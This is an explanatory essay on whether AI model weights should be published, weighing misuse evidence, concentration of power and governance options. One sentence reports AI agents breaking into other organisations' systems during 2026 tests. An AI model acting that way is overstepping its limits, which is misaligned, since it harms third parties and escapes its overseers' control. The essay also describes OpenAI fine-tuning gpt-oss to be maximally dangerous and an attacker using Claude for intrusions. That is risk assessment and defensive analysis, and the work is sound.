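Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued in a December 2026 statement to Congress that the freedom to build with AI should belong to all Americans, "not limited to a handful of companies", and that open models make this possible. Nvidia gains from open models because it sells the chips that run them and owns Hugging Face, where people download them. Huang was also answering questions about how Nvidia's most advanced chips reach China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell chips.

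Yann LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thinks a few companies should not control all of these assistants, just as they should not control all newspapers. Mark Zuckerberg made a security argument for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that large institutions with more computing power could use open models to keep smaller bad actors in check, and that closing models would not keep them secret from China because spies would steal them. He has since become more selective about what Meta should publish.

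Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that his company's lasting value lay in its team. Publishing weights also attracts users and engineers who might otherwise choose an American product.

### The arguments for restriction, and the evidence of misuse

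Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests. A government can't reverse the publication of weights, so open models would have to be tested before release. Amodei has also said that the comparison with open-source software is misleading, because people can't read a model's weights the way they can read a program's source code.

Huang and Amodei disagree less than they may seem to, since Huang also asks for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Tom's Hardware points out that no law defines these terms. The main question is whether any safeguard is appropriate for a dangerous model if users can remove that safeguard.

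*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that critics should measure how much harm open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss, by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology only slightly ahead of other open models. This was good evidence that publishing gpt-oss added little danger in 2025, but it doesn't apply to stronger models.

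Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned the victims. No developer could have done that if the attackers had been running an open model on their own machines. Because developers can't monitor that kind of use, the fact that few attacks using open models have been documented is weak evidence that few happen.

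At least one case of military use is well documented. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military uses. But the worst incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, involved models from companies that keep the weights of their strongest models private.

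Defenders also benefit from open models. Tom's Hardware notes that security researchers use versions without safeguards to find vulnerabilities without depending on a cloud service that may refuse the same request. Hospitals can use them to analyse patient records without sending the records to an outside company. Alignment researchers need weights they can change, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested ran their experiments on a small open model.

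The evidence supports publishing weak and moderately capable models, which have clear benefits and seem to add little danger. The case is much weaker for publishing a future model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because attackers can copy a model file faster than defenders can distribute a vaccine.

### How caution can concentrate power

Restricting access could leave a few companies or officials with abilities nobody else has. Withholding finished models widens the gap between what a company's staff can use and what the public can use, while pausing development does not. At the recent rate of progress measured by METR, a company that keeps each new model to itself for four months has a system that can finish tasks about twice as long as the best one on sale can. It could use that advantage in business or politics before anyone else knew about it.

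Licensing would give similar power to the government. Parekh writes that Amodei's November proposals amount to something close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. In June, Amodei wanted the power to block releases to cover only four specific risks, and he wanted companies protected from political favouritism. He still wants a defined process, but an agency would have a lot of discretion in judging whether safeguards are good enough for a model's abilities. An administration could use that discretion to punish a company it disliked. Companies already in favour might also support rules that keep newcomers out.

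Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, and that a government could use it to watch every citizen or command drones that carry out even unlawful orders. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is allowed to use in that case. This idea is promising because it limits the government's advantage without requiring anyone to publish model weights.

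OpenAI relies more on competition, which it thinks helps prevent a concentration of power. It wants many companies to succeed under common limits on superintelligence. But if only five companies compete, everyone else still depends on them. Open release has bottlenecks too, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and owns the main site for sharing models.

### Options between open and closed

A developer can be open about its safety techniques, goals and plans without publishing its models. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom answered that developers should share safety techniques, and that openness about goals and plans is generally good too.

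Staged access lets developers learn from a small group of users before they admit more. They can start with security teams, expand to approved customers and then the public, and stop if they find serious misuse. This gives defenders a head start, but only while no comparable model is freely available. Developers also choose the early users unless someone else sets the criteria.

Public compute gives researchers access to chips rather than to the weights of dangerous models, and whoever runs the machines can refuse a harmful project. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each did about as much work as an H100, the machine would take about 53 days to do 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take Isambard-AI more than seven years. A machine of this size lets universities study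 capable models and train smaller ones but not compete at the frontier, which may be an advantage for people who want more scrutiny of AI without more competition to build the most capable models.

Taxes, public ownership or a "Windfall Clause" could spread AI companies' profits more widely. A company that adopted the clause would promise to give away part of its profits once they reached, for example, 1% of the world's economic output, which is over $1 trillion a year. If it made $1.2 trillion and gave away a fifth, each person in the world would get about $29. That money could fund important projects in poor countries, but it would not replace many lost wages unless profits grew much larger. Amodei suggests income support and "universal capital accounts", which would give everyone investments of their own. However, owning a small share of a company's profits doesn't give people any control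 over its decisions.

Citizens' assemblies could give the public some control over AI. Organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, then give them time to question experts and make recommendations. Seger and colleagues think such an assembly has a stronger claim to legitimacy than an open consultation, where participants volunteer. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends discussing abortion in 2016 and 2017, and its recommendations led to a referendum that changed the constitution.

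AI companies have tried weaker versions of such assemblies. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. But Anthropic designed the exercise and could ignore the answers. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites a criticism that such schemes give the public little chance to challenge the industry's power. An assembly would have more influence if a law required a company to follow its recommendations or publicly justify refusing. Assemblies would be best suited to questions that don't change with every new model, such as how much risk the public will accept and who should be allowed to stop a release.
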